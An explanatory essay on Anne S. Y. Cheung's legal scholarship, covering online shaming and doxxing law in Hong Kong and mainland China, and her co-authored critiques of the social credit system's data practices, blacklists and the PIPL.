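# Anne S. Y. Cheung on algorithmic governance, social credit and AI regulation in China

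## Cheung's career and early privacy work: online shaming, Hong Kong law and cloud computing

Anne S. Y. Cheung (張善喻) is a professor of law at the University of Hong Kong. She writes on privacy, free expression and how crowds, companies and governments use personal data. According to her university profile, *Prof. Anne Cheung*, she studied law in Hong Kong, Toronto and London and earned a doctorate at Stanford. Her doctoral research was on self-censorship and press freedom during Hong Kong's transition from British to Chinese rule, and in 2003 she published the book *Self-Censorship and the Struggle for Press Freedom in Hong Kong*. The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin lists her, in *Anne Cheung, Prof. Ph.D*, as co-director of the Law and Technology Centre Hong Kong and a member of the institute's Scientific Advisory Council. She has also sat on a working group on data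 regulation at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI.

In much of her early writing on privacy, Cheung argues for limits on what people may publish, but she had a background in press freedom and was not hostile to online speech. In the late 2000s she followed the blogs of about 40 mainland judges, expecting to find heavy self-censorship. Instead she found judges arguing for reforms and discussing politics, corruption and their own cases, according to the University of Hong Kong's *The Review 2009* (2009).

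### Two legal systems and a yardstick

Hong Kong came under Chinese sovereignty in 1997 but kept its common law courts and its own statutes under "one country, two systems". Its general data protection law, the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance (PDPO), dates from the mid-1990s, and article 14 of its Bill of Rights protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. Neither applies on the mainland, where courts apply national codes and the Supreme People's Court issues interpretations that bind lower courts. The mainland had no general data protection statute before the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021.

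To judge how a system treats personal data, Cheung and her frequent co-author Yongxi Chen use three data protection principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

- **Limits on collection.** A library has no business asking a borrower for a medical history.
- **Limits on use.** A clinic that holds a patient's phone number for appointments may not pass it to an insurer's sales team.
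- **Access and correction.** Someone whom a bank has wrongly recorded as a defaulter can see the file and make the bank put it right.

They later applied this yardstick to China's social credit system (SCS), a mainland set of policies, databases, blacklists and rewards for judging whether people and firms are "trustworthy". A 2014 State Council plan gave the system its present shape. If one authority blacklists a person, for instance for ignoring a court judgment, many others may then impose restrictions on that person.

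### The human flesh search

Cheung studied online shaming before she studied how the Chinese state judges its citizens. In a human flesh search (*renrou sousuo*), internet users work together to identify someone and publish that person's private details, usually to shame them. In *A Study of Cyber-Violence and Internet Service Providers' Liability*, Cheung (2009) collected several mainland examples. The targets included a pharmacist who had killed a kitten on camera and a thirteen-year-old who had complained on television about violence and pornography online. Wang Fei's case was the first to put the practice itself before a court.

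Wang's wife killed herself in Beijing at the end of 2007. She had written on her blog about his infidelity and blamed him for her decision. Angry readers found and published contact details for Wang, his family and the woman they took to be his lover. People left death threats outside his and his parents' homes. He resigned from his job as the pressure grew and could not find other work as a designer. In March 2008 he sued Zhang Leyi, a friend of his wife who had set up a website, and two larger sites, Daqi and Tianya. All three sites had hosted the discussion and the contact details.

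In December 2008 the Chaoyang District People's Court ordered Zhang to pay 5,000 yuan and Daqi 3,000, together about 6% of the 135,000 Wang had claimed. Tianya owed nothing, because it had removed the material within a reasonable time. The judges described privacy as covering personal life, information, space, secrets and anything else a person would rather not share, and held that disclosing such things without permission violates it.

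That definition mattered more than the money because earlier interpretations from the Supreme People's Court had tied the disclosure of private facts to reputational harm, so a plaintiff could lose if his reputation had not suffered. But the same judges also condemned Wang for breaching the spirit of the Marriage Law and offending public morals. Cheung worried that plaintiffs would now need "clean hands", a phrase from English equity, where a court may refuse to help a claimant who has behaved badly. Human flesh searches mostly target people who have done something others despise, so a clean-hands rule would deny protection to the people who need it.

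Cheung aimed her remedy at websites because posters are numerous and usually anonymous, and victims seldom know whom to sue. She proposed a notice-and-takedown system, under which a provider need not monitor its pages but is liable for the harm if it fails to act quickly once someone notifies it of defamatory or private material. She modelled the system on European and English law. She thought it gave victims more protection than American law, under which AOL had escaped liability despite its delay in removing posts that linked a man to the Oklahoma City bombing. She also wanted to avoid criminal penalties, and with one-party rule in mind, she limited the scheme to people suing in a private capacity, excluding officials and public figures.

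The proposal suits privacy better than defamation. Moderators can recognise a home address or phone number at sight, which is why Cheung wanted the law to list such categories. They cannot easily tell whether an accusation is true, as a Beijing court had noted in 2008 when it refused to hold Tianya liable for a post about a singer's private life. A company that risks damages only when it refuses a request has good reason to delete whatever anyone complains about, and mainland companies already had official reasons to delete many posts. Mainland legislators nevertheless wrote a notice-and-takedown rule into the Tort Liability Law of December 2009, which also listed privacy as an interest separate from reputation.

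### Privacy for people in the wrong

Nobody disputed that Wang had been unfaithful. Other targets of online shaming misbehaved in public, like the South Korean student who refused to clean up after her dog in a subway carriage and later left her university. Why should the law give such people any claim to privacy?

English courts usually ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". In an early draft of *Revisiting Privacy and Dignity*, Cheung argued that this test serves people shamed online badly because it is open to subjective interpretation, an act in plain view lowers the expectation of privacy, and the claimant's own fault seems to weigh in favour of free expression.

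In the published version, Cheung (2014), in *Revisiting Privacy and Dignity*, looks for a firmer basis for privacy in dignity and distinguishes two meanings of the word. Dignity can mean a person's standing in the eyes of others, which can be lost through bad conduct and which defamation law protects only against falsehood. It can also mean the worth every person has by being human, which no misconduct cancels. Cheung ties privacy to this inherent worth. The truth of a story therefore determines whether its subject deserves a good reputation, but not whether a crowd may humiliate him and publish his address. It also matters little that a few bystanders saw the original act, because the injury comes from attaching a name, a workplace and a family to it before an enormous audience. Mo, in *Privacy and Publicly Available Information*, raises the related problem in Hong Kong law that someone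 who uploads pictures of himself may not have consented to an investigator searching through them.

The cases Cheung cites support her argument unevenly. She draws most hope from the European Court of Human Rights. In *A v. Norway*, the applicant had served a sentence for murder. After two girls were murdered near his home, journalists reported that police had questioned him, and they showed where he lived and worked. He lost his job and had to move away, and two other men were later convicted. The reports were largely accurate and did not name him, but the court found for him because they falsely implied that he might be the killer. The court also spoke of honour and reputation throughout. That reasoning would not help Wang Fei, because the damaging implication about him was true. *Karakó v. Hungary* comes closer to Cheung's principle. The judges said that a person may deservedly lose society's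 esteem without losing personal integrity, but they ruled against the applicant, a politician whom the media had criticised.

English case law also worried Cheung. Max Mosley, then head of Formula One's governing body, won damages after a tabloid published pictures of his sexual activities with prostitutes. The judge held that privacy law protects even conduct that others find perverse, but when setting damages he considered how far Mosley had brought the distress on himself. Cheung thought the clean-hands rule was returning through the calculation of damages.

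An obvious objection to Cheung's view is that exposure sometimes works where official channels do not, and she gives the best example herself. A young man ran over two students on a Chinese campus and, according to an allegation that spread online, tried to drive off while boasting that his father was Li Gang, a deputy police chief. Internet users took up the case, and he went to prison for six years. Cheung accepts that privacy should yield when officials abuse power or when someone commits a serious crime. But she argues that the response must be proportionate, and that public interest in a wrong does not justify strangers hunting a person down, publishing his personal details and harassing him.

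That is persuasive for the dog owner but much less so for Li Gang's son. His story mattered because of who his father was, so identifying him was the point of the exposure. Cheung also wavers over how strong the right is. She sets out to show that privacy should never give way to "so-called freedom of expression" in online shaming, but later grants that it is never absolute and leaves the exact dividing line for another occasion.

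### Doxxing and the public interest

Doxxing means publishing someone's personal data without consent, often to intimidate or punish them. Cheung (2021), in *Doxing and the Challenge to Legal Regulation*, reports that during the Hong Kong protests, the city's Privacy Commissioner received 4,400 doxxing-related complaints between mid-June 2019 and early January 2020, a 75-fold increase over 2018.

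| Whom the complaints concerned | Share |
|---|---|
| Police officers and their families | 36% |
| Members of the public who supported the government or police | 30% |
| Protesters | 20% |
| Members of the public who criticised the government or police | 10% |
| Officials and public servants | 4% |

Officers had stopped wearing identifying numbers during the protests, and protesters looked for other ways to identify them. Cheung treats this as an attempt by the powerless to police the police, while she regards doxxing by the pro-government side as a weapon for silencing dissent. Her own figures make this contrast less clear, because nearly a third of the complaints concerned ordinary people who had little power and had only voiced support for the authorities.

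Cheung's argument is stronger when she turns to the courts. In October 2019 Hong Kong judges granted three interim injunctions against disclosure. One protected staff of the newspaper *Apple Daily*, and another restricted access to voters' names linked with their addresses. The third, sought by the Secretary for Justice and the Commissioner of Police, covered the personal data of all police officers and their families. It applied even to job titles and office addresses if the disclosure was intended or likely to intimidate, harass or "pester". The judge later exempted genuine journalism but rejected the idea that police misconduct could excuse doxxing, remarking that two wrongs do not make a right. Cheung objected that the Secretary, acting as guardian of the public, had sought protection only for the police and their families and had left doxxed protesters without a representative. She also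 pointed out that the order bound everyone, although the UK Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that a claimant cannot sue an unidentifiable defendant. She thought the order was close to legislation but made without the consultation that legislation involves.

Cheung instead proposes a limited public interest defence. It would cover disclosures made to identify people with a public duty and hold them to account for alleged legal wrongdoing, including a police officer's refusal to show a warrant card. The discloser could publish only information that identifies the person and relates to the alleged wrongdoing, not home addresses or relatives' details.

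Her defence is narrower than her sympathy for the protesters might suggest. She cites work by Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues, who examined more than 5,500 doxxing files and found the victim's address in over 90% of them and family details in about half. If Hong Kong's files were similar, her defence would have covered very few of them. It is also difficult to apply in practice, because the person who publishes decides that there was wrongdoing, and a court considers the question only after the name is public.

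Hong Kong's legislature did not give citizens with no link to the news media the general defence that Cheung had asked for. The handbook containing her chapter appeared in June 2021, and new doxxing offences took effect on 8 October, according to *The Personal Data (Privacy) (Amendment) Ordinance 2021*, published by the Privacy Commissioner's office (PCPD). The lower-tier offence covers anyone who discloses personal data without consent, either intending to harm the person or their family or being reckless about such harm. The higher-tier offence applies when harm actually follows, and carries up to five years in prison and a fine of HK$1 million. The existing defence for lawful news activity in the public interest "remains intact", according to the PCPD's leaflet *Doxxing Is a Criminal Offence*.

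Complaints have since dropped from several thousand in 2021 to 144 in the first half of 2026. The commissioner credits the law, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *香港私隱公署上半年接2990宗投訴升逾六成* (2026). But the mass protests behind the earlier surge had largely ended in 2020, before the offences existed, so complaints might have fallen somewhat even without the law. The offences now reach well beyond politics. Ma's *Dashcam row allegedly involving singer David Lui could be referred to police* (2026) reports the privacy watchdog's warning that resharing a viral dashcam clip without consent may break the anti-doxxing law. Online shaming of the kind Cheung wrote about in 2009 can now be a crime in Hong Kong, although at the time she hoped to deal with it on the mainland without criminal law.

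### What counts as personal data

The doxxing offences are part of the PDPO and apply only to "personal data" as defined there. In 2013 Cheung published an evaluation of Hong Kong's data protection from 1995 to 2012 in the journal *International Data Privacy Law*. In slides for an earlier talk, *Personal Data Protection Before HK Courts*, Cheung (2011) showed that judges had had few chances to interpret the ordinance. Between 1996 and 2010 the commissioner's office handled 10,465 complaints. Only 145 cases went to the Administrative Appeals Board, and 15 reached the courts. Among complaints from 2003 onwards, 46% concerned use without consent and 23% improper collection. Cheung considered the law fairly settled for doctors, employers and public authorities' exemptions, but still unsettled for the media and the internet.

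In one of the media cases, which bears directly on shaming, the magazine *Eastweek* had published a photograph of a woman in the street and mocked her appearance. The court's majority held that taking the picture might have been unfair but fell outside the ordinance. It was not "collection" of personal data because the magazine had no interest in who she was. A dissenting judge would have included information about anyone the publisher has identified or seeks to identify. A human flesh search often begins with such a picture of a stranger. On the majority's reasoning, the photographer may have collected no personal data, but the people who then try to name the stranger are plainly interested in her identity.

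The other case concerned Shi Tao, a mainland journalist who went to prison after Yahoo's Hong Kong company gave mainland authorities his registration details, log-in records and some of his emails. In considering whether the company had breached Hong Kong law, the commissioner reasoned that an internet address and log-in data were only indirect evidence about an individual. They led to a phone number, a business address and a computer but could not, in the commissioner's view, conclusively identify a person, although the authorities had found Shi.

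Mobile phones raise the same difficulty more acutely, as Cheung discussed in a 2014 article, "Location Privacy: The Challenges of Mobile Service Devices", in *Computer Law & Security Review*. A single position may reveal little about a phone's owner, but a month of positions will usually show where the owner sleeps, works and worships, even with no name attached. In her later chapter on doxxing, Cheung calls location data, and above all a home address, "undeniably private", because a stranger who knows the address can wait outside and learn a person's movements and habits.

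Shi Tao's records also crossed a legal border, as data routinely do in cloud computing. A cloud provider may keep copies of a customer's files on servers in several countries and move them as capacity allows, often without the customer knowing where they are. Several states can then claim authority over the same file, and their rules may conflict. It can also be unclear whether the customer, who decides what the data are for, or the provider, who holds them, is responsible for a leak or must respond to a police demand. Cheung and Rolf H. Weber, a Swiss law professor whose work on online regulation she had cited in 2009, edited a collection on these issues, *Privacy and Legal Issues in Cloud Computing* (2015). When it appeared, almost twenty years after Hong Kong's PDPO took effect, the government had still not brought into force the ordinance's section restricting transfers of personal data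 out of the territory.

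## The 2017 study of social credit legislation and the "transparent self"

After studying how crowds expose people, Cheung turned in 2017 to how authorities keep files on them. In *The Transparent Self under Big Data Profiling*, Chen and Cheung (2018) compared the local laws that Chinese cities and provinces were using to build the SCS and assessed them against the three data protection principles. The article is in the 2017 volume of the *Journal of Comparative Law* but appeared in February 2018, and some of the law had changed by then.

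The title refers to *The Transparent Society* (1999), in which David Brin expected technology to make all of society transparent. Chen and Cheung reply that only powerless individuals have become transparent, while the state and large companies remain opaque. Residents do not know what counts towards their scores, how the state system uses those scores or how anyone interprets their data. The treatment of administrative penalties, which agencies impose without going to court, illustrates this imbalance. Local agencies had tended to refuse activists' requests for penalty decisions, although anonymised copies would have let the public check how officials used their powers. From 2015 the central government told agencies to publish such decisions with the names of the people punished.

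### Why the authors studied local law

The State Council's 2014 plan set out aims, but local legislation determined which records officials could collect and who could see them. More than 35 local governments had joined the social credit system by 2016. Since the mainland had no general data protection statute, residents also relied on this local legislation for most of their data protection.

The legislation consists of "regulations", passed by a people's congress, and "rules", issued by a city or provincial government. Rules are binding, but only regulations can create rights that residents can enforce in court.

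| Place | Date | Issued by | Are records about individuals public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaanxi | November 2011 | People's congress | Generally not |
| Wuxi | December 2015 | People's congress | Generally not |
| Shanghai | December 2015 | Government | Credit authority decides |
| Wuhan | July 2016 | Government | Generally not |
| Hangzhou | August 2016 | Government | Credit authority decides |
| Hubei | May 2017 | People's congress | Yes, unless another law says otherwise |

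Wuhan is the capital of Hubei, so from July 2017 the city's rules and the province's regulation pointed in opposite directions.

This legal survey is better supported than the article's opening pages, which rely partly on press reports and describe a system that rates every citizen. The authors concede in those pages that nobody outside the system could tell whether an algorithm produced any ratings. Their main findings are about records, so they hold whether or not a national score exists.

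### Two kinds of credit information

Mainland law treats a missed loan payment and an unpaid metro fare very differently. The loan record is financial credit information, governed by a 2013 regulation on credit investigation (also translated as "credit reporting") that draws partly on the US Fair Credit Reporting Act. A credit bureau generally needs the borrower's consent to collect personal information, and the bank must tell the borrower before it reports a default. Other parties cannot see the record without the borrower's consent unless a law allows it, and the borrower can inspect and correct it.

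The fare record is public credit information, meaning records bearing on a person's trustworthiness that authorities and public services produce or collect. The State Council's *Administrative Regulations on the Credit Reporting Industry* (2013) do not cover it, because Article 2 exempts state organs, and bodies with delegated public functions, when they handle information to perform their duties. Local social credit legislation copied parts of the financial credit regime but mostly left out its consent and notice requirements.

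The study's objection to the lack of consent is weaker than its objection to the lack of notice. Few fare-dodgers or tax evaders would agree to a record of what they did, and the OECD principles themselves require knowledge or consent only "where appropriate". Notice is harder to do without, because people cannot challenge a record they have never heard of.

### Collection

Chen and Cheung name fare evasion as a common entry in public credit records, alongside disturbances in hospitals by patients unhappy with their treatment. If an inspector catches a passenger without a ticket on a city metro, the operator, as a public service provider, can send the record to the city's public credit platform. In most places nobody has to get the passenger's consent or notify her, so she may first learn of the record when an office rejects her application.

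The platforms held identity details, such as ID and social security numbers, and both good and bad credit records. Bad records covered unpaid taxes and fees, ignored court judgments, administrative penalties, liability for safety or environmental accidents, bans from an industry, and fraud in business, exams or benefit claims. Local governments drew up the lists, usually through their development and reform departments, with little involvement from local legislatures. The only data the laws banned were genetic data, blood type, fingerprints, illnesses and religious beliefs.

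Some places went beyond official records. Wuxi and Hubei let the credit authority gather records from private credit firms, industry associations or the media. Hangzhou accepted reports from the public after checking them with the person concerned and the responsible agency.

Hubei was the main exception to the lack of safeguards. Its regulation required consent before the authority collected records from non-state organisations and gave people a right to notice when an agency transferred a damaging record, though other laws could override that right. Such rules may not be followed in practice. Shanghai had required consent for non-government records since 2004, yet its platform collected car rental records, overdue library notices and electricity payments without consent.

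### Use and publication

Once the fare record is on the platform, other agencies can consult it. They must do so when they issue licences, punish breaches, buy goods, grant subsidies or manage civil servants. These checks support combined punishment, in which many authorities impose restrictions on a blacklisted person. By December 2016 the national exchange platform had collected records from 37 State Council departments and 31 provincial-level regions. The 2017 study predicted that most agencies across the country would soon have access to one another's records.

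The local laws departed furthest from the principle limiting use by letting agencies reuse records for unrelated purposes. An operator recorded fare evasion to collect fares, but an agency deciding on a subsidy could use the same record, and the passenger had no right to object. National measures from 2016 required agencies to use shared data only for a specified purpose, but the local laws gave the agency that supplied a record no way to specify one. Some local laws required logs of who viewed or changed records, which may help to catch officials who view records without authorisation but do not prevent authorised use for an unrelated purpose.

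The rules were stricter for companies, which needed a person's authorisation to see unpublished records. Chen and Cheung doubted that this requirement worked in practice for Sesame Credit, a scoring service that Alibaba had launched in 2015. Its data sources included the Shanghai and Hangzhou government platforms. The company said it released scores only to users who had signed up and authorised access, but a score appeared as soon as a user accepted the agreement. Chen and Cheung inferred that the company had probably collected and processed the data already and was obtaining authorisation retrospectively, which neither city's rules allowed. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an automated query sent after the user accepted could also return a score within seconds. China's central bank had considered licensing Sesame Credit and seven other firms for personal credit ratings,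 but decided against it in 2017, partly because some applicants had abused personal credit information.

Outsourcing created another way for residents' data to be used without their consent. Shanghai's credit authority had hired a leading credit rating company to develop scores for 24 million residents from their public records. The company also sold ratings and advice to local consumers, and no local law regulated such contracts. Chen and Cheung warned that the company could exploit the records for its own business, but they did not report that it had done so.

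Publication is the part of the SCS closest to the online shaming that Cheung had studied earlier, since the 2014 plan explicitly relies on public criticism and moral pressure. Cheung and her co-author do not oppose publication altogether. They accept that people have a vital interest in knowing who endangered food or drug safety, and that naming those who defy court judgments serves a compelling purpose. They object to publication for the broad category of deliberate refusals to perform legal obligations, which includes every evasion of an administrative penalty. The underlying offences vary greatly in gravity, agencies decide less openly and impartially than courts do, and a court may later overturn the penalty.

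The passenger's single unpaid fare would hardly count as serious misconduct. But if an agency fines her and she does not pay, that does count, and her name could appear online, possibly without a court hearing. The borrower can also end up on a public list, but only if he ignores a judgment that his lender won after a court hearing.

Cheung could find little support in privacy law. Some mainland lawyers objected that mandatory publication would reveal matters such as infidelity or an illness hidden from a spouse. But under the prevailing civil law doctrine, information was private only if it did not concern the public interest or other people, so a breach of the law might not qualify. The doctrine also did not protect people against public authorities. Cheung had already argued, in her work on dignity, that misconduct does not cancel a person's claim to privacy. The 2017 article relies on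 data protection principles instead, although her earlier argument would have answered the doctrine directly.

Shanghai, Wuhan and Hangzhou cut off access to bad records after five years, following the financial regime. But no local law regulated what third parties did with published records, so a copy on a private website could outlast the official one.

### Access and correction

If the inspector wrote down the wrong ID number, the record could be assigned to the wrong person. Local legislation generally allowed that person to see the record after proving her identity and to dispute it. The authority then had to check the record and fix any error. Chen and Cheung welcomed these protections but saw a problem when the authority refused to correct a record.

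Under the Administrative Litigation Law, people could sue agencies mainly over violations of personal and property rights, which did not include privacy. To sue over anything else, they needed a specific law or regulation that allowed it, and a government's own rules were not enough. Chen and Cheung therefore concluded that rights of access and correction were enforceable only in Shaanxi and in two Jiangsu cities, Wuxi and Taizhou. In Hangzhou, the wrongly recorded passenger could request a correction but could not sue if the agency refused. The borrower had civil rights against a private bank or credit bureau wherever he lived. Chen and Cheung do not explain why their list omits Hubei, although elsewhere in the article they discuss a regulation passed by its people's congress.

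The State Council's *Regulations on Open Government Information of the People's Republic of China* (2007) offered a possible workaround under national law. They gave people access to government information about themselves, "such as" tax, fee, social security and medical records, and let them request corrections. A social credit record about unpaid taxes fits this list clearly, but a fare record fits less clearly. The authors doubted how useful the right was because of court decisions on personal archives.

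### Xie v. Education Bureau of Rugao City

A personal archive (*geren dang'an*) is a dossier that schools and employers compile throughout a person's life. It contains grades, work appraisals, political activities, awards, punishments and dismissals. The Communist Party set up the system in 1956, mainly for students and employees of state bodies, and uses the files to select and judge officials.

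Xie, a primary school teacher, lost his job in 1983 after the education authority accused him of violating family planning policy. Decades later he used the 2007 information regulations to request his archive, hoping to learn how officials had reached the decision. The bureau refused, citing a 1991 rule on officials' archives, issued jointly by a party organ and the State Archives Administration, that bars people from consulting their own files. In October 2011 the Rugao court upheld the refusal, ruling that personal archives are not "government information".

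Chen and Cheung argue that the court plainly misapplied the law. The 2007 regulations define government information as anything that agencies produce or obtain in their work and keep in recorded form, a definition that covers an archive held by an education bureau. The regulations are also newer than the 1991 rule and rank above it, so they should prevail in a conflict. Yet courts in Jiangsu, Shandong and Inner Mongolia blocked access to archives on the same basis in 2016.

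The study also relies on a commentary that defended the Xie ruling by calling archives secret matters of the party and state. It attributes the commentary to the Supreme People's Court, but according to its own footnote, someone from the Rugao court wrote it for an official judicial news site. The commentary shows how that court justified itself and carries much less authority than the attribution suggests.

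Chen and Cheung infer from these cases that party rules could also override access to social credit records. Both kinds of file are used to judge how well people follow state-approved standards, and the 2014 plan calls for "integrity archives" on groups such as civil servants and judges. The government also wants universities to keep honesty files on cheating and unpaid loans, and these files overlap with students' personal archives. The inference is strong for those students but much weaker for the metro passenger, whose record comes from a transport operator and has no obvious place in a personnel file. Chen and Cheung acknowledge that they do not know whether the SCS will operate separately from the archives, and none of the cases they cite involves a social credit record.

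### What later law changed

Shanghai closed several gaps before the article was published. Its people's congress passed the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Social Credit* (2017) in June 2017, and they took effect on 1 October, although the article still describes them as a draft. By the article's own test, residents now had enforceable rights to access and correction. The city's credit centre must flag a disputed record within one working day and decide within five, or pass the dispute within two days to the body that supplied the record, which then has five. If a court overturns the decision behind a record, the centre must delete the record within three working days of being told.

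They also limit what the platform may hold to items in a catalogue, which is published after public consultation on the draft. The catalogue includes administrative penalties if the agency followed ordinary procedures and the breach was not slight. A single unpaid fare therefore seems to be excluded, unless another law or state provision includes it. Agencies must announce which items they check, and they may not impose an unpublished punishment. But consent is still required only for "market" credit information from companies, and the penalties are uneven. The credit centre risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan for unauthorised queries, while an agency that breaks the rules on catalogues or queries faces an interview, a correction order, a warning or official criticism.

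The national information rules changed less, and partly for the worse. China Law Translate's *Open Government Information Regulations of the P.R.C* (2019) gives the revised text, in force since May 2019. People can still ask agencies to correct records about themselves, but they no longer have an express right to see those records and must use the general procedure for requesting information. Agencies may now withhold information on "personnel management", which gives them a firmer basis for refusing a request like Xie's. They must publish penalty decisions only where they believe these have a definite social impact, so they still have discretion over which ones to publish. Separate rules cover public transport, and if an operator fails to disclose information as those rules require, passengers can appeal to its supervising department.

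The PIPL went furthest. It applies to state organs and to bodies with delegated public functions (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). They don't need consent for processing necessary to their statutory duties, but they may not go beyond what those duties require. They must notify people unless secrecy rules apply or notice would impede their work. People anywhere on the mainland can request access to their data and correction of it, and can sue if the data holder refuses, which on paper ends the advantage of Shaanxi, Wuxi and Taizhou.

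The statute now addresses several of the article's other complaints. Anyone who outsources processing must set its purpose by contract and supervise the contractor, who may not use the data for anything else. A company that relies on consent, as Sesame Credit did, must explain the processing before it begins and obtain fully informed consent. Reuse of published records must stay within reasonable limits, and needs consent if it would seriously affect the person. Mondaq's *China's GDPR Is Coming*, a commentary on the draft law, notes that article 1039 of the Civil Code also binds state organs and their staff, whom the older privacy doctrine did not cover.

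The law might undermine some local schemes. It requires state organs to process data under powers and procedures set by "laws or administrative regulations", which in mainland usage come from the national legislature and the State Council. On a strict reading, an agency that shares a fare record under a city's rules alone lacks the necessary legal basis. The statute has no provision for schemes already running on such rules.

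Two large gaps remain. An agency can refuse access on the same grounds that excuse it from giving notice, so a claim that disclosure would impede its work may defeat the request. Where the law has separate provisions on government archives, those apply instead, an exception that Linklaters' *Data Protected* also highlights. Chen and Cheung's point about the ranking of legal norms could help a future plaintiff like Xie here, since the ban on reading one's own file came from a joint party-state rule rather than a statute, but courts ignored that ranking in 2011 and 2016 and could do so again.

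Enforcement against the state depends heavily on the state. A company that seriously breaches the PIPL risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, while a state organ faces a correction order from its superiors or from the departments that handle data protection, and sanctions on the staff responsible. Procurators can sue when a breach affects many people, but they are also part of the state. The 2019 information rules provide for no independent oversight or appeals body, according to RTI Rating's *China* (2020), and do not override secrecy provisions in other laws.

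The 2017 article's evidence of practice mostly predates these reforms and gives little reason to assume that agencies will comply. Shanghai collected records without the consent its own rules required, and courts repeatedly refused people access to their files. The central bank's decision on licences shows that regulators could act firmly, but it restrained private companies rather than agencies. Successful lawsuits against agencies over credit records would be better evidence that the new rights work than the wording of the PIPL. The PIPL also relies on the SCS for enforcement, since article 67 requires violations of the law to be entered in credit files and made public.

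## The 2021 "data state" argument and the dispute over what social credit is

In their 2017 study, Chen and Cheung examined individual records and the local laws behind them. In their 2021 *Law & Social Inquiry* article, *From Datafication to Data State*, they consider the combined effect such records could have. Datafication means turning behaviour into digital data that someone can evaluate. They define a data state as one that monitors, evaluates and controls its subjects through datafication and leaves them little room to defend their autonomy. They argue that the SCS could turn China into a data state, not that China already is one.

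### Three functions and two mechanisms

National policy documents on the SCS never define "credit" or "social credit", so Chen and Cheung classify the system by what it does.

| Function | What it judges | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Financial credit rating | Whether someone will repay a debt | Easier or harder borrowing |
| Market regulation and social governance | Whether someone obeys the law and keeps commitments | Blacklists and combined punishment |
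| Promotion of official values | Whether someone lives up to state-approved morality | Mostly rewards |

The central bank runs the first function. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, oversees other kinds of credit evaluation.

Officials had to broaden the meaning of "credit" considerably to cover all three. In the early 2000s it concerned loan defaults. Officials then extended it to broken contracts, in 2007 to tax evasion and counterfeit goods, and in 2014 to conduct that harms the environment or public safety. A 2018 national standard defines credit as the willingness and ability to fulfil promises, but it counts legal duties and duties "reasonably expected by society" as promises, so breaching fire safety rules counts as breaking a promise. Some central bank officials who had helped to design the financial system questioned the wider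 concept.

Two mechanisms put these judgments into effect. The first is combined punishments and incentives, on which national authorities had issued more than fifty memoranda by October 2020, each for a sector or industry such as taxation or tourism. Authorities quickly adapt blacklists to new priorities. In spring 2020, for example, many provinces began listing people who evaded quarantine or hid their contact with suspected COVID-19 patients. Redlists, the opposite of blacklists, first covered law-abiding businesses and later added young volunteers and large charitable donors.

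The second mechanism is a pair of state-run databases. The central bank's database holds financial credit information. The other, the NDRC's National Public Credit Platform, was launched in 2015 and holds blacklists, redlists, penalties and licences. All party and state authorities can consult it.

### A judgment defaulter in the system

If a lender wins a court judgment and the borrower still does not pay, the court can put the borrower on its list of defaulters and publish his name and details of the case on a national website. Under a 2016 memorandum between the Supreme People's Court and several ministries, courts also send the list to government agencies, party departments and financial institutions. The borrower can no longer buy plane or high-speed rail tickets or join the civil service, and his children cannot attend expensive private schools. Courts in some cities have advised such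 schools to check applicants' parents against the list.

Between 2013 and 2020, 15.78 million people were placed on the list, according to Chen, Engelmann and Grossklags (2023) in *Social Credit System and Privacy*. They add that members of the public often find blacklisting effective and even reasonable. Chen and Cheung also accept that publishing defaulters' names has greatly helped courts enforce their judgments, but they object to two features of the system that they think better drafting would not fix.

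The first is decontextualised evaluation. Someone who sees the label "untrustworthy" cannot tell whether the borrower hid his money or lost it. The label also puts him in the same category as polluters and tax evaders, although honesty, solvency and obedience to regulations are different qualities that matter in different settings. A bank has more reason to care about his unpaid debt than about someone's breach of tourism rules, yet the State Council has encouraged authorities to "guide" banks towards charging people labelled untrustworthy more for loans. The court's list is meant for people who refuse to pay, so the objection that a borrower may have lost his money applies mainly where judges fail to separate them from people who cannot pay.

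The second defect is semi-automated, disproportionate punishment. Computers match people against the blacklists, and each authority that imposes a restriction relies on the first authority's finding without reinvestigating the facts. Officials still decide which restrictions follow from which label. The automation therefore consists of shared lists and database matching, and does not require artificial intelligence.

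The results can be strange. A 2018 notice bars from high-speed trains both people who defy court orders to pay debts and people whom the authorities have punished for smoking in railway carriages. Someone who lies about being a blood relative of their spouse when registering a marriage cannot register a business for trusted-trader status with customs. Chen and Cheung trace such results to the label. A court or agency fits the original penalty to the offence, but authorities with no responsibility for the offence then add penalties because of the label, without fitting them to the offence. They conclude that combined punishment defeats any serious attempt at proportionality. That goes too far, since a legislature could grade the restrictions and confine them to related fields, though it would have to give up the official motto that whoever breaks trust in one matter will meet obstacles everywhere.

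The bar on debtors' children attending private schools is the hardest case. Officials defend it as a way to stop parents from spending money they owe to others. Chen and Cheung compare it to the "guilt by kinship" of political campaigns from the 1950s to the 1970s. The official defence makes sense for high fees, which the parent pays. But in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, Jamie Horsley mentions a student who wrongly lost a university place because his father had not repaid a bank loan, and the defence cannot justify that.

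### From blacklists to a data state

The larger argument in *From Datafication to Data State* has six steps:

1. Officials decide what counts as trustworthy, often without legislation, and the concept can cover almost any conduct.
2. Records follow a person everywhere. A citizen's credit code is the identity card number, which also links to tax, social insurance and household registration data.
3. Authorities act on the record without examining the person's circumstances.
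4. If the three functions merge and connect to other surveillance, the state will be able to evaluate nearly all of a person's life.
5. People cannot realistically leave such a system or challenge it as a whole. They may get a wrong entry corrected, but no court can review whether the system is constitutional.
6. They will therefore arrange their lives around their records, and China will have become a data state.

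The first three steps describe blacklists as they stood in 2020, and the evidence for them is good. The fourth is a condition, and Chen and Cheung could offer only local signs that it was coming true. One was the link between the SCS and "grid management", under which local staff divide neighbourhoods into small cells, collect information about residents and look for risks to social stability. In some cities, the system automatically forwarded residents' credit records to the agencies that police the grid. Another was a scheme in Shandong province that let people exchange points from an ideological study app for cheaper bank loans. But the central bank tried to keep moral judgments out of creditworthiness, while the NDRC wanted to bring them in.

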